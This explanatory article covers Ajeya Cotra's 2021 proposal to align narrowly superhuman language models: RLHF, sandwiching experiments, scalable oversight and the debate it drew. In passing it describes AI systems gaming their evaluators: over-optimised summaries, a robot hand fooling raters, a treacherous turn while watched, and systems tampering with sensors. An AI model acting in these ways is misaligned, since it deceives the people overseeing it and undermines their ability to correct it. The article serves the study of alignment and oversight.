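# The 2021 proposal to align narrowly superhuman language models

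## GPT-3 and training from human feedback before March 2021

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published a proposal for a new kind of experiment in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. She called the work aligning narrowly superhuman models. A model is narrowly superhuman if it outperforms a given group of people at a particular task, or if researchers could get it to, even if it does not outperform the best experts. Her leading example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described the year before. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a vast amount of writing about illness, but its medical advice did not reliably reflect that training. Cotra wanted researchers to work out how people can train such a model to give the best answers it is capable of when it has more knowledge than they do. She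 saw this as practice for a time when models have more knowledge than anyone.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, lists its staff's writings on advanced AI on its website, starting with a report from 2015. Ajeya Cotra joined as a research analyst in July 2016, according to her staff biography. In September 2020 she released a draft report forecasting when AI might transform the world. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2021, she described herself as a senior research analyst working on AI and cause prioritisation, which means working out which problems most deserve a philanthropist's money. She led the organisation's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours.

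### A model that continues text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a piece of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from a filtered scrape of the public web, 22% from a smaller, higher-quality collection of web pages, and the rest from books and English Wikipedia. To write new text, the network predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

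Nothing in that procedure refers to truth or to the interests of the person typing. Suppose somebody describes a rash and asks what to do. The web has advice pages from clinics, but it also has many forum threads where strangers offer guesses or anecdotes. If the question is phrased like a forum post, a forum reply is the likely continuation, so a good predictor of web text will tend to write one, whatever medical knowledge it has picked up elsewhere.

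Brown and colleagues' results show how much of GPT-3's knowledge an instruction alone can fail to bring out. They tested the model on trivia and factual questions without access to outside documents, first with only an instruction and then with solved examples, typically 10 to 100, added before the question. The model's parameters stayed fixed. Accuracy rose from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions and from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA. A few dozen examples can hardly contain the answers to all the other questions, so most of the facts behind the additional correct answers must already have been in the model. Brown and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose more on WebQuestions because the wording of its questions, or the style of answer they call for, was unlike GPT-3's training data.

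The researchers also tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which requires a model to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the plain prompt indicates that the word must end the sentence, so a text predictor gives some probability to words that would continue it. GPT-3 scored 76.2% on the plain version and 86.4% when the researchers recast the task as filling in a blank and gave several examples. With one example, it scored 72.5%, lower than with none.

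Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to use knowledge or skill that it has but does not show by default. Prompting with examples takes little effort, but the LAMBADA figures suggest that it is unreliable. It also requires someone who can write good examples, which is a problem if the model might have more knowledge than the people available to write them.

### Alignment, outer and inner

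Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI team behind the summarisation work described below, defined alignment in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". "Trying" is a loose word to use of a text predictor, but the definition separates misalignment from lack of knowledge, which are easy to confuse. A model that gives bad medical advice is misaligned if its training pointed it at something other than good advice, but not if it only lacks the medical knowledge.

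Training can go wrong at two points, and Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave each a name. Outer alignment concerns whether the training signal rewards what people want. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model actually pursues what the signal rewarded. Their toy illustration of the inner problem is an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red. Put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, and it may head competently for the red objects, because "reach the door" and "reach something red" earned exactly the same reward all through training. (Strictly, Hubinger and colleagues reserve the inner problem for models that themselves search for options scoring well on some internal objective. Later writers often use the term more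 freely.)

Next-token prediction fails at outer alignment as an objective for training a medical adviser, because even a perfect predictor of web text would reproduce bad advice wherever bad advice usually comes next.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The obvious fix is to train on a signal that does reflect what people want, and Brown and colleagues listed learning the objective from humans as one promising way past the limits of pure prediction. Nobody can write down a formula for good advice, or even for a good summary, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a second model to people's judgments and then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and others with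 popularising the method in its present form. The version that matters most for Cotra's proposal appears in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes work at OpenAI to train models to summarise Reddit posts.

The researchers first take a model pretrained on general text and train it on demonstrations, which are summaries written by people, so that it learns to produce summaries. This step still uses next-token prediction. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly odd synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

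Next, a person reads a post and two candidate summaries and picks the better summary. Much of the method's appeal is that judging a summary is often easier than writing one.

The researchers then fit the reward model. This is a copy of the summarising model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. Write y⁺ for the summary the person preferred and y⁻ for the other. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

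loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives one summary 1.5 and the other 1.0. σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model predicts a 62% chance that a person will choose the first summary. If the person does choose it, the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.47. If the person chooses the other one, the loss is −log 0.38, about 0.97, and training makes a larger adjustment, lowering the first score and raising the second. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding ten to every score would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

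In the last step the summarising model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the summarising model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The quantity it maximises also contains a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ].

Here π_new(y | x) is the probability the model in training assigns to the summary, and π_start(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to it before reinforcement learning began. With β at 0.05, the value in the main runs, a summary that is now twenty times as probable as at the start loses about 0.15 from its score. The penalty encourages some variety. More importantly, it keeps the model's summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on, for which its scores are meaningful.

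### What the summarisation experiment found

Many Reddit users end a long post with a one-line summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues filtered a large collection of these posts down to 123,169, about two thirds of them on relationships, and used the posters' summaries both as demonstrations and as a baseline for comparison. They trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the full GPT-3.

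Much of the effort went into recruiting, training and supervising the labellers. In an earlier OpenAI project, hired labellers had preferred summaries that mostly copied sentences from the text, so the model learned to write summaries that the researchers thought poor. This time the researchers first did many comparisons themselves. They gave paid training to recruits from a freelancing site and two labelling firms, and kept those who met a threshold for speed and agreement. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. The researchers also gave labellers regular feedback and a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4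 points). Labellers therefore matched a researcher's judgments about as well as another researcher would have. Even on this modest task, people disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons.

Training on human feedback improved the summaries. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own. For a model ten times the size, trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries, but labellers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after controlling for length.

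This result has several limitations. The posters were not professional summarisers, and labellers gave full marks, seven out of seven, to 23% of their summaries, compared with 45% of those from the larger feedback-trained model. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to gather a matching quantity of carefully written demonstrations. The experiment therefore cannot separate the gain from using comparisons from the gain from more and better human work. The task was also within the labellers' abilities, since they could always read the post.

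Stiennon and colleagues' most instructive result shows how training against a reward model can fail. They trained summarising models against an earlier version of their reward model, from lightly to very heavily, and asked labellers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' opinions diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the higher a summary scored, the worse labellers thought it was. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the over-trained model's summary opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and later includes swearing. Summaries of unrelated posts contained the same "stubbornly postponees" and ended with the same pleas for help.

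This is a small example of outer alignment failure. The reward model approximated human judgment fairly well on ordinary summaries but was useless on strange ones, and optimising hard against it produced strange ones. In this case anybody can see that the output is rubbish, and a stronger penalty fixes it.

### When people cannot judge the output

It is worse when bad output looks good to the people rating it. Casper and colleagues recount a 2020 example in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping, so the raters rewarded it. Raters could likewise approve fluent but wrong medical or legal advice from a model that knows more than they do. Scalable oversight is supervision that stays accurate as models become more capable than their supervisors. Casper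 and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper, which used it for supervising models well with limited resources. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training models to help with the evaluation.

Christiano had been working on one way to do that. It relies on decomposition, which means splitting a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can make reliably. For example, a person can answer questions about single parts of a hundred-page design document and combine the answers to find its largest risks, which nobody could name at a glance. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a scheme called iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the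 person assembles a reply. The model then trains to produce such replies directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. If all goes well, the result approximates a huge team of copies of that person. In the idealised version, called HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues had tested amplification only on toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a small network, with a hand-written program standing in for the person. They said the results gave no evidence about whether people can break up real tasks in this way.

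## What the March 2021 post asked researchers to do

Cotra wrote the post as her personal view and asked readers to argue with it. Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to prioritise this kind of work, and she told readers that it was not seeking grant applications. People at OpenAI and DeepMind had thought along similar lines, and she had developed her own version of the idea in discussions with Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. She was fairly confident that some existing models could outdo some people, and that this would let researchers work on a small version of the problem of supervising superhuman systems. She was much less confident about the particular projects she listed.

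### The health-advice question

Cotra's main example was a sick person deciding whom to ask for advice. She guessed that GPT-3 had absorbed enough about symptoms and remedies to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, and she thought its answers to certain prompts were suggestive evidence for this. By default, though, it produced forum-style replies, which she compared to an improvisation game.

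She then asked how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 does can get it to give the best health advice it can, and how they could tell that they had succeeded. She had in mind workers with no medical training, hired through a site such as Mechanical Turk to give the model feedback.

The second question is easy to overlook. Suppose workers rate GPT-3's medical answers, researchers train it on the ratings, and the workers eventually approve of nearly everything it writes. GPT-3 may be giving the best advice it can. It may also be giving advice only as good as the workers' own, or have learned a reassuring tone that they mistake for competence. The workers' approval would be equally high in all three cases, so someone who does know medicine has to check the answers.

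GPT-3 could be narrowly superhuman at health advice relative to Reddit users even if it gave worse advice than any family doctor. Cotra wrote that models in 2021 beat all people only in clearly defined domains such as games.

### Why Go is a poor test case

Cotra rejected AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a system to practise on, although it is superhuman in a much stronger sense than GPT-3. It makes better moves than the top human players, and she thought it probably makes moves they could not reliably recognise as good. Her reason was that a computer can determine exactly who has won a game of Go. Training on wins and losses for long enough therefore brings out everything the program can do, without anyone having to judge individual moves. Inner alignment problems might still appear at some scale, but the training signal already rewards what people want.

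Cotra called a task fuzzy if nobody can write down an adequate automatic measure of success for it, such as the final score in a game. Her examples included summarising, answering questions, giving advice and writing stories. The usual substitutes are demonstrations and ratings, and the quality of both depends on the people who supply them. There is no reason to expect a model that imitates laypeople's medical advice to give better advice than laypeople do. A model trained on their ratings can do better, but the ratings stop helping once the raters can't tell which of two answers is better.

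A model might therefore surpass the best its overseers can demonstrate, or the best they can recognise. Cotra's term "narrowly superhuman" covers both, but she was more interested in the second, which is the higher standard. In the comments under the post, she wrote that if the term meant beating the overseers' evaluations as well as their demonstrations, she would argue that nobody had yet published any such work.

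### A recipe for a project

The post includes what Cotra called a project-generation formula. Researchers pick a fuzzy task on which they have some reason to think a current model, given the right training signal, could clearly outperform a chosen group of people. They then work through three steps.

1. **Reward learning.** Find a training procedure with which those people can get the model to do the task better than they could, and ideally better than they could recognise without help. The procedure should not depend on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject in a way that would fail to carry over to other subjects.
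2. **Scalability and competitiveness.** Argue, or show by experiment, that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each instance of the task took 10 or 100 times longer to demonstrate or evaluate.
3. **Interpretability and robustness.** Study how the trained model behaves and remove whatever faults have crept in, such as lying or veering into nonsense.

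The second step rules out many methods that would otherwise work. For example, a panel of laypeople might judge medical answers soundly by spending a whole day on each one. If the answers were a hundred times longer, the panel would need a hundred days for each, making the method useless for the long, complicated outputs that Cotra was ultimately worried about.

Cotra knew of no paper that completed all three steps. The nearest was the summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, which she thought had done an easier version of the first step and a bit of the other two. On reward learning, the trained model beat the posters' demonstrations but did not really exceed what the labellers could evaluate. The one exception, which she called straightforward but meaningful, was that careful handling of the labellers and their ratings had produced a better model than a naive use of human ratings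 would have. She found no explicit argument for scalability in the paper, though the method hardly depends on the subject matter and might extend to harder tasks if combined with decomposition. On the third step, the researchers had found and fixed the bizarre over-trained summaries, but they had not studied in depth how the model worked.

Cotra acknowledged that her formula leans heavily towards outer alignment. She could imagine other fruitful projects built around inner alignment, and she did not expect her formulation to be the best one. She also thought that interpretability and robustness deserved their own projects, on tasks chosen because they make those problems hard, rather than because they make the reward hard to specify, as in her formula.

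### What counts

This description could cover almost any project, so Cotra added some tests. She treated fit as a matter of degree, and considered a project better the less obvious it was how to align the model. The tests describe central examples, and she expected some work that failed one or two of them to still be useful.

The post asked researchers to fine-tune an existing large model. Fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less than training from scratch, so many more researchers could afford it. A project should begin when somebody notices that a model seems to have a skill it is not using, as with GPT-3 and health advice. Cotra suggested starting from a model with far more than a billion parameters, because larger models are more likely to exceed people at something interesting. The smaller of Stiennon and colleagues' two models, with 1.3 billion parameters, barely meets that standard.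 She was less confident in recommending generative models, such as GPT-3 or the music generator MuseNet, over image classifiers and game-playing systems.

Cotra asked researchers not to make the model bigger, because she wanted them to use the abilities it already had rather than add new ones. Training GPT-4 would not count, she wrote, and in any case next-token prediction is about as far from a fuzzy signal as one can get. She did not think scaling models up was always bad, but she wanted people to be able to do this work without taking part in it.

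Cotra wanted projects to involve human feedback. If a model can reach superhuman performance without it, somebody has probably found a formula for success or a dataset that demonstrates it, and the task is not fuzzy enough. She doubted that demonstrations alone would be enough, unless researchers found a clever way to assist the demonstrators, and she expected most projects to need RLHF. Self-driving cars mostly don't meet the human feedback requirement. Their makers use large networks mainly to recognise objects, and train them on labelled images. For the driving itself, simple measurements such as the distance to other cars, the position in the lane and the smoothness of acceleration are probably an adequate signal.

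The last test is that the project should produce something useful. Someone should be able to turn the result into a product with further design and engineering. Cotra reasoned that if nobody would want the finished model, the task was probably too simple to have posed much of an alignment problem.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed an experimental design she called sandwiching to address the second half of the health-advice question, how anybody can tell that a model is doing its best. The model's potential ability at the task is between that of non-expert overseers and that of expert overseers. The experiment tests whether the non-experts, with help, can supervise the model as well as the experts can.

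The post illustrates the procedure with a coding example. Software engineers write short functions that solve simple puzzles, and they give feedback on the model's attempts at other puzzles. The researchers fine-tune the model on this material and record how well it does, which sets the expert standard. They then start again from the original model, with overseers who cannot code or could not solve the puzzles themselves. The researchers may give these overseers any help they can devise except the engineers' expertise. They fine-tune the model on the overseers' feedback and compare this second model with the first.

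A computer can check a short function by running it on test cases, so this task is fuzzy only if the researchers keep such tests out of the training. The other two examples are closer to the real difficulty. In one, experts in economics or physics train a model to give long answers to questions in their field, and people who know very little about the field try to train one that does as well. In the other, people fluent in both English and French train a translation model, and the group trying to match them is fluent in one language and barely knows the other, or has only a dictionary. Cotra noted that Lample and others had done something similar for translation in 2018, though without human feedback.

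She guessed that the non-experts would need some combination of four kinds of help:

- Other models could help them form better judgments, for instance by explaining technical terms or by finding and summarising relevant papers.
- Researchers could break the problem up and distribute the pieces among many people, as in Christiano's HCH.
- The model could explain what it is doing in simpler terms that connect to things the overseers already understand.
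- Researchers could get better at training the overseers, and at separating their good judgments from their mistakes.

With such help, a person who cannot read code might still do a fair amount to evaluate it. If the model has written two functions for the same puzzle, an assistant model could look for an input on which their outputs differ, such as a list with a repeated number. The overseer cannot tell which function is correct, but she can read the puzzle and decide which output is right for that list. Her answers over many inputs amount to a judgment of the code. This depends on the assistant, because she will approve a faulty function if the assistant never finds an input that exposes the bug.

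In this design, the expert-supervised model sets the standard and shows that it is achievable. Without this comparison, a poor result from the non-experts would be hard to interpret, because the model might have been unable to write those functions even with good supervision.

Cotra was unsure whether anyone could run such experiments in 2021, because models might still be too weak to give an overseer meaningful help. If they were, she thought researchers should continue with projects like the summarisation work, since there was plenty to learn about RLHF itself, and watch for when sandwiching became possible. She thought that might happen within a couple of years.

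One commenter suggested that instead of looking for non-experts, researchers could more easily take people who can do the task and give them too little time or withhold some of the facts. The commenter acknowledged that this is a poor model of the eventual problem, in which people will need to supervise work that they lack the right concepts for, or could not understand even after years of study.

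### No data from the experts

In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called sandwiching the most promising idea in the post, though he doubted that anyone would solve the problem in general without major conceptual progress. He thought the idea was interesting because the experts must be "completely and totally absent from the training process", with none of their data entering it, and he expected many readers to miss this requirement. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasised it more as a major goal. Her appendix had already mentioned taking care to keep the experts' knowledge out of the tools that assist the non-experts.

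The rule blocks the obvious shortcut of fine-tuning on expert answers. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that the whole problem would be too easy for ordinary supervised learning. For example, anyone who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 can fine-tune it on a corpus of such advice. That may well produce a good medical adviser, but it doesn't show what to do when the model has surpassed the experts and no such corpus exists.

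The extent of the ban is less clear than Wentworth's wording suggests. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, restated the design at Anthropic with a strict rule that non-experts may use no help from experts, including anything experts have already written. In the medical case, they may not consult the medical literature. The paper describes this as closely following Cotra's proposal, but Cotra had allowed her translators a dictionary, and her first kind of help included a model that fetches and summarises papers, which experts presumably wrote. The strict version better represents a future in which no human has written the relevant paper. The looser version is closer to how a layperson would check medical advice, but success under it would be less impressive.

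Even the strict rule covers only the supervision, and GPT-3 had already been trained on a great deal of expert writing before any experiment began. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem pretraining leakage and raises it as a limitation of its own experiments at OpenAI, in which weak models stand in for weak human overseers. The problem applies equally to sandwiching. A model trained on many doctors' answers may need little supervision to answer like a doctor. A future model will have no human-written examples of superhuman medicine to learn from, so its best knowledge could be harder to draw out.

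### Measuring the result

Cotra's post gives no formula for how well the non-experts have done. Burns and colleagues supplied one for their own experiments, under the name "performance gap recovered", and it fits sandwiching with people as well:

share of the gap closed = (aided non-experts − unaided non-experts) / (expert standard − unaided non-experts).

In an invented example, doctors mark answers to a set of health questions as acceptable or not. Laypeople working alone give acceptable answers to 55% of the questions, and a model fine-tuned by doctors gives acceptable answers to 85%. Other laypeople fine-tune the same original model with the help of an assistant model and a procedure for breaking questions into parts, and it reaches 73%. Their method has closed 18 points of the 30-point gap between 55% and 85%, or 60% of it.

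Now suppose someone on the team had tried to improve the assistant by training it on a few hundred answers written by doctors, and the final score was 82%. The formula gives 27 out of 30, or 90%. Some of those 27 points came from the doctors and would be lost in a setting with no doctors to ask. The researchers can't tell how many unless they rerun the experiment without the doctors' answers.

Expert knowledge can also influence the result when the model receives no expert data. A team might try twenty ways of helping the laypeople, have doctors score each resulting model, and publish the best. Each run follows Wentworth's rule, but the doctors' scores determine which method is chosen. Bowman and colleagues address this by separating the work into two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying until they are convinced that the model is doing the task well, and only then do the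 experts examine it. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the method, then run the inner loop again. The aim is to find methods that let non-experts succeed on the first attempt, with no verdict to learn from, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models. Burns and colleagues report that they compared their results with the correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks during that work.

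The percentage also depends on the choice of baseline. In the invented example, the 55% baseline is the score of the laypeople's own answers. Suppose a model fine-tuned on their unaided feedback would already have scored 65%. Then the assistant and the procedure account for only 8 points, which is 40% of the remaining gap. Both percentages are legitimate, but they measure improvement over different baselines. A narrow gap also makes the percentage unreliable. If unaided laypeople score 82% and the expert standard is 85%, one point of random error moves the result by a third of the gap.

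The 60% figure doesn't measure safety, because the formula treats all the remaining failures alike, whether they are harmless omissions or dangerous dosage errors. Bowman and colleagues want the outer loop to end with a judgment of how often a method fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be.

Sandwiching assumes that experts roughly agree with one another. Steiner thought that this holds for medicine but not for moral advice. If non-experts and experts disagree about abortion, it is unclear why training should push the non-experts' model towards the experts' opinions. Cotra replied on a related point that she saw no special line around morality, and that what mattered was how hard it is for evaluators to tell what is going on. Her answer does not seem to address this worry, because evaluators can understand a moral question and still disagree, and then sandwiching has no expert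 standard to aim for.

### When no expert is better than the model

Sandwiching requires people who are better at the task than the model. In an appendix, Cotra considered what to do when a model beats every human at a fuzzy task, such as picking stocks. Her starting assumption was that methods that had worked in sandwiching would have a good chance of continuing to work. If the same tools had helped people at several skill levels, in several domains, to match those more skilled than them, and the tools contained no expert knowledge, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working just as the model went from slightly worse than the best human to slightly better. If so, researchers could do most of the development while experts were still available to check it. The argument is much weaker for a model far better than the experts.

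She also suggested some more direct checks. The first is a version of sandwiching in which the experts get help too. Top hedge fund analysts train one stock-picking model and ordinary people train another, both with the best available assistance. If the assistance is good enough, the overseers' own expertise should hardly matter, and the two models should behave alike. Disagreement would show that the method still relies on what the overseers already know. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the same assistant could have misled both groups in the same way.

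Researchers could also run a check by training one model on the aided analysts' feedback and another on which stocks actually rose over a year, then comparing the two. This uses hindsight, since a good outcome is usually easier to recognise after the fact than to bring about. Cotra accepted this as a research tool but was uneasy about using it to train the strongest systems, because sufficiently capable systems could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to observe outcomes, and by then nobody would have practised doing without them.

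The most speculative suggestion was to build interpretability tools that reveal why a model makes the choices it does. Researchers could test these tools on AlphaGo Zero. If professional players could learn new things about Go by using them to examine the program's workings, that would be some evidence that the tools reveal real reasons, and analysts could later use them on a stock-picking model.

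### Demski's objection to "narrowly"

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had no objection to the research but thought the name misdescribed it. He asked what GPT-3 is not superhuman at, if it is narrowly superhuman at medical advice. It could equally be said to know more than the average person about chemistry, mechanics or politics, and a technique that got good medical advice out of it would probably get good advice of any kind. Taken seriously, the claim implies that GPT-3 is something like a mild superintelligence that imitates ordinary people, so that an unknown part of its ability doesn't show in its output. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, is narrow, and Demski connected this with Cotra's reason for setting it aside, which was that it has no hidden knowledge to bring out.

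Demski also questioned whether GPT-3 had the knowledge in a usable form. It might somehow represent what is true about medicine separately from how various kinds of people get it wrong, in which case training could remove the errors. Or it might represent only what people say about illness, with nothing to distinguish the true claims from the false. In that case, someone able to tell good advice from bad would have to supply the truth, and Demski thought Cotra's project would be "basically doomed". He expected the reality to lie somewhere between these extremes.

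A commenter, magfrump, defended a claim closer to "narrowly superhuman". He or she thought GPT-3 probably had no general way of separating truth from error, but might have picked up a few simple and valuable patterns, such as how people's circumstances predict a drug's side effects. Demski saw no reason for medicine to be special, so if GPT-3 had hidden competence there, he would expect it in many other professions too.

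Cotra agreed that the name was awkward. She had considered "partially superhuman", and wanted to keep "superhuman" in some form because the point was to practise on models that surpass their overseers. She noted that for any task, some people do better than GPT-3 and others do worse. Demski then proposed describing the work as getting models to reveal inaccessible information. Cotra thought this suited advice but was a poor fit for writing stories or solving programming puzzles. She agreed that the work depends on strongly suspecting that a model could do better than people, whether or not it already does. She ended up suggesting that researchers look for areas where a model's lacklustre performance seems mostly due to misalignment rather than a lack of capability, though she conceded that both terms are fuzzy. Demski said he liked this framing better.

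Bowman and colleagues later defined the two terms in a way experimenters can apply. A model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest amount of good data, gets it to perform well. It is misaligned if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. These definitions also suggest a rough test of Demski's worry. Doctors could correct a few hundred of GPT-3's answers. If its advice then improves on illnesses they never mentioned, it must already have had some way of telling good medicine from bad. If it improves only on the illnesses they covered, the doctors were supplying the knowledge, and laypeople could not have taken their place.

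## Why practice on existing models was supposed to reduce risk, and the rival aims

Better health advice from GPT-3 would have been useful in itself, but Cotra was mainly concerned with much more capable systems, which could do catastrophic harm if people failed to supervise them properly. She thought people would supervise those systems better if they had already practised on weaker ones. Engineers usually make progress by building a prototype, seeing what goes wrong and building another. Alignment researchers had had little chance to work this way, because until about 2019 they had no access to models that could beat people at fuzzy tasks.

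Much of the argument is about timing. Cotra wanted researchers to first encounter serious failures in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, while they still had time to study them properly instead of rushing out a patch under competitive pressure. One such failure is the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well while it is weak or watched, then behaves harmfully once it can get away with it. She feared that people would put off learning to align models on fuzzy tasks and do only the minimum needed to sell products. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, disputed much of her draft but explicitly agreed with this part.

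One commenter thought the contrast favored Cotra's proposal too much, since other alignment research would continue whether or not anyone took up her idea. The commenter also thought nuclear engineering was a better comparison than engineering in general, because a careless prototype can itself be dangerous and people had to learn a lot of physics before they could build anything safely. Cotra's argument relies on GPT-3 being much less dangerous than a reactor, so the commenter's worry matters more as the practice models become more capable.

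### Three ways practice could pay off

The most mundane benefit is know-how and infrastructure. Cotra expected that any successful approach would probably learn from human feedback and use other models to improve on raw human judgment. If so, a lot depends on whom to hire as judges, how long to train them, what to ask them and how to combine their answers, and on whether researchers can collect good feedback without first building the tools. OpenAI's early trouble with its summary labellers shows how badly such details can go wrong. Cotra thought people would work most of this out eventually, but that doing it sooner and better could still matter, especially if powerful AI arrived soon.

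The commenter who raised nuclear engineering objected that polishing the details is unproductive, or even a waste, before anyone knows which method to use. The objection seems right for elaborate tooling built around one technique, but it is less convincing for the quality control of human ratings, which almost any method that relies on people would need.

Practice would also give people better assistants before more powerful AI arrived. If researchers made each generation of models as useful as possible on fuzzy tasks, people would have more trustworthy forecasts, policy advice and research help, including help with alignment, when the next generation arrived. Part of Cotra's reasoning was that anybody can train a model to pursue clicks or money, because these are easy to measure. Unless someone learns to train models on goals that are hard to measure, such as good science, each new model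 gives people chasing clicks a further advantage over people doing science.

Cotra added a more speculative version in a footnote and credited it to Owen Cotton-Barratt. The idea was that models might jump from not very useful to extraordinarily useful on some important tasks simply because nobody had tried to bring out their abilities earlier. She doubted the strong form of this because she thought markets rarely leave such large gains unclaimed.

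The most ambitious hope was to find or test a lasting solution. Some researchers were looking for a single, fairly clean algorithm that would keep working however capable the model became. Cotra wasn't sure one exists. If it does, researchers could use experiments to test parts of existing proposals, such as Christiano's iterated amplification, and might also discover a solution along the way.

Cotra's reason concerns how models generalise. Suppose laypeople's ratings of medical answers fit two lessons equally well, "give correct advice" and "give advice that laypeople approve of". Conceptual researchers mostly wanted methods that would work even if a model trained on such ratings always learned the wrong lesson. Cotra thought it quite plausible that no method can meet that standard, but that some method works given how neural networks actually tend to learn, which only experiments can show.

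Yudkowsky disputed this in his comments on the draft. Cotra had called the conceptual researchers' assumptions roughly "pessimal", meaning the worst possible, and he replied that they aptly described humanity's whole experience with machine learning. She answered that a worst-case assumption is still one even when it is likely to be true. She also knew many machine-learning researchers who were hopeful because they saw networks generalising in human-like ways, though she was undecided herself. Yudkowsky also said people would not find a clean algorithm in time. The field had taken decades to replace one simple component of neural networks with a better one, and he expected the first dangerous systems to contain the equivalent of the old component.

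Some people told Cotra that the search for a lasting solution was the only benefit that mattered, because the others would come anyway. In the published version, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she guessed that it would account for between a third and three quarters of the value, rather than more than 90%. She thought all three benefits would probably come anyway, but that researchers could speed up or improve each of them. Her guess implies that know-how and better assistants account for between a quarter and two thirds of the value, so a project could be worth doing even if it contributed nothing to a permanent solution. She gave no calculation for the range, so it is best read as an intuition.

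### The comparison with other research

Cotra sorted existing alignment research into three genres and said she supported all of them. She claimed that her own proposal came closer to practising what people would eventually have to do.

Conceptual research is pen-and-paper work that mixes mathematics and philosophy, like that done at MIRI and by Christiano. Cotra guessed that more people would find experiments on large models tractable than conceptual research. Funders and peers could also judge more easily whether a paper was progress, which would help junior researchers get useful mentorship. Results on real models would impress machine-learning researchers who had no prior interest in alignment.

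The commenter quoted above saw a danger in these attractions. If experimental work offers more jobs, more prestige and a larger audience, newcomers will choose it, and the experiments may drift towards problems that can be solved without the strange conceptual work. The field may also agree too early on what to work on. Cotra's ban on easy tasks guards against some of this, but only if researchers follow it.

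Another genre uses gridworlds (simple worlds laid out as a grid) and games. Researchers set up a small environment in which a known problem appears, such as a program exploiting a flaw in its reward, and then try to fix it there. Cotra thought work on large models was more likely to carry over to more capable systems, because researchers must deal with messy details and with models that already outperform their overseers at some real task. She expected gridworlds to fall out of use as larger models became easier to work with.

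David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thought this undervalued small experiments with toy models, which reproduce one phenomenon in a setting simple enough to understand. For instance, researchers could build a small system containing information that its overseers cannot access directly, then look for ways to extract it. Such a project would meet almost none of Cotra's criteria, but he considered it about as valuable as her projects and much cheaper.

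Cotra replied that people should generally practise on something as close to the real thing as they can. She thought work on toy models was less likely to produce practical know-how or better assistants, and might miss some lasting solutions that depend on how large models in particular behave. She accepted that large models take more time and money, and that a toy setting is sometimes the right choice.

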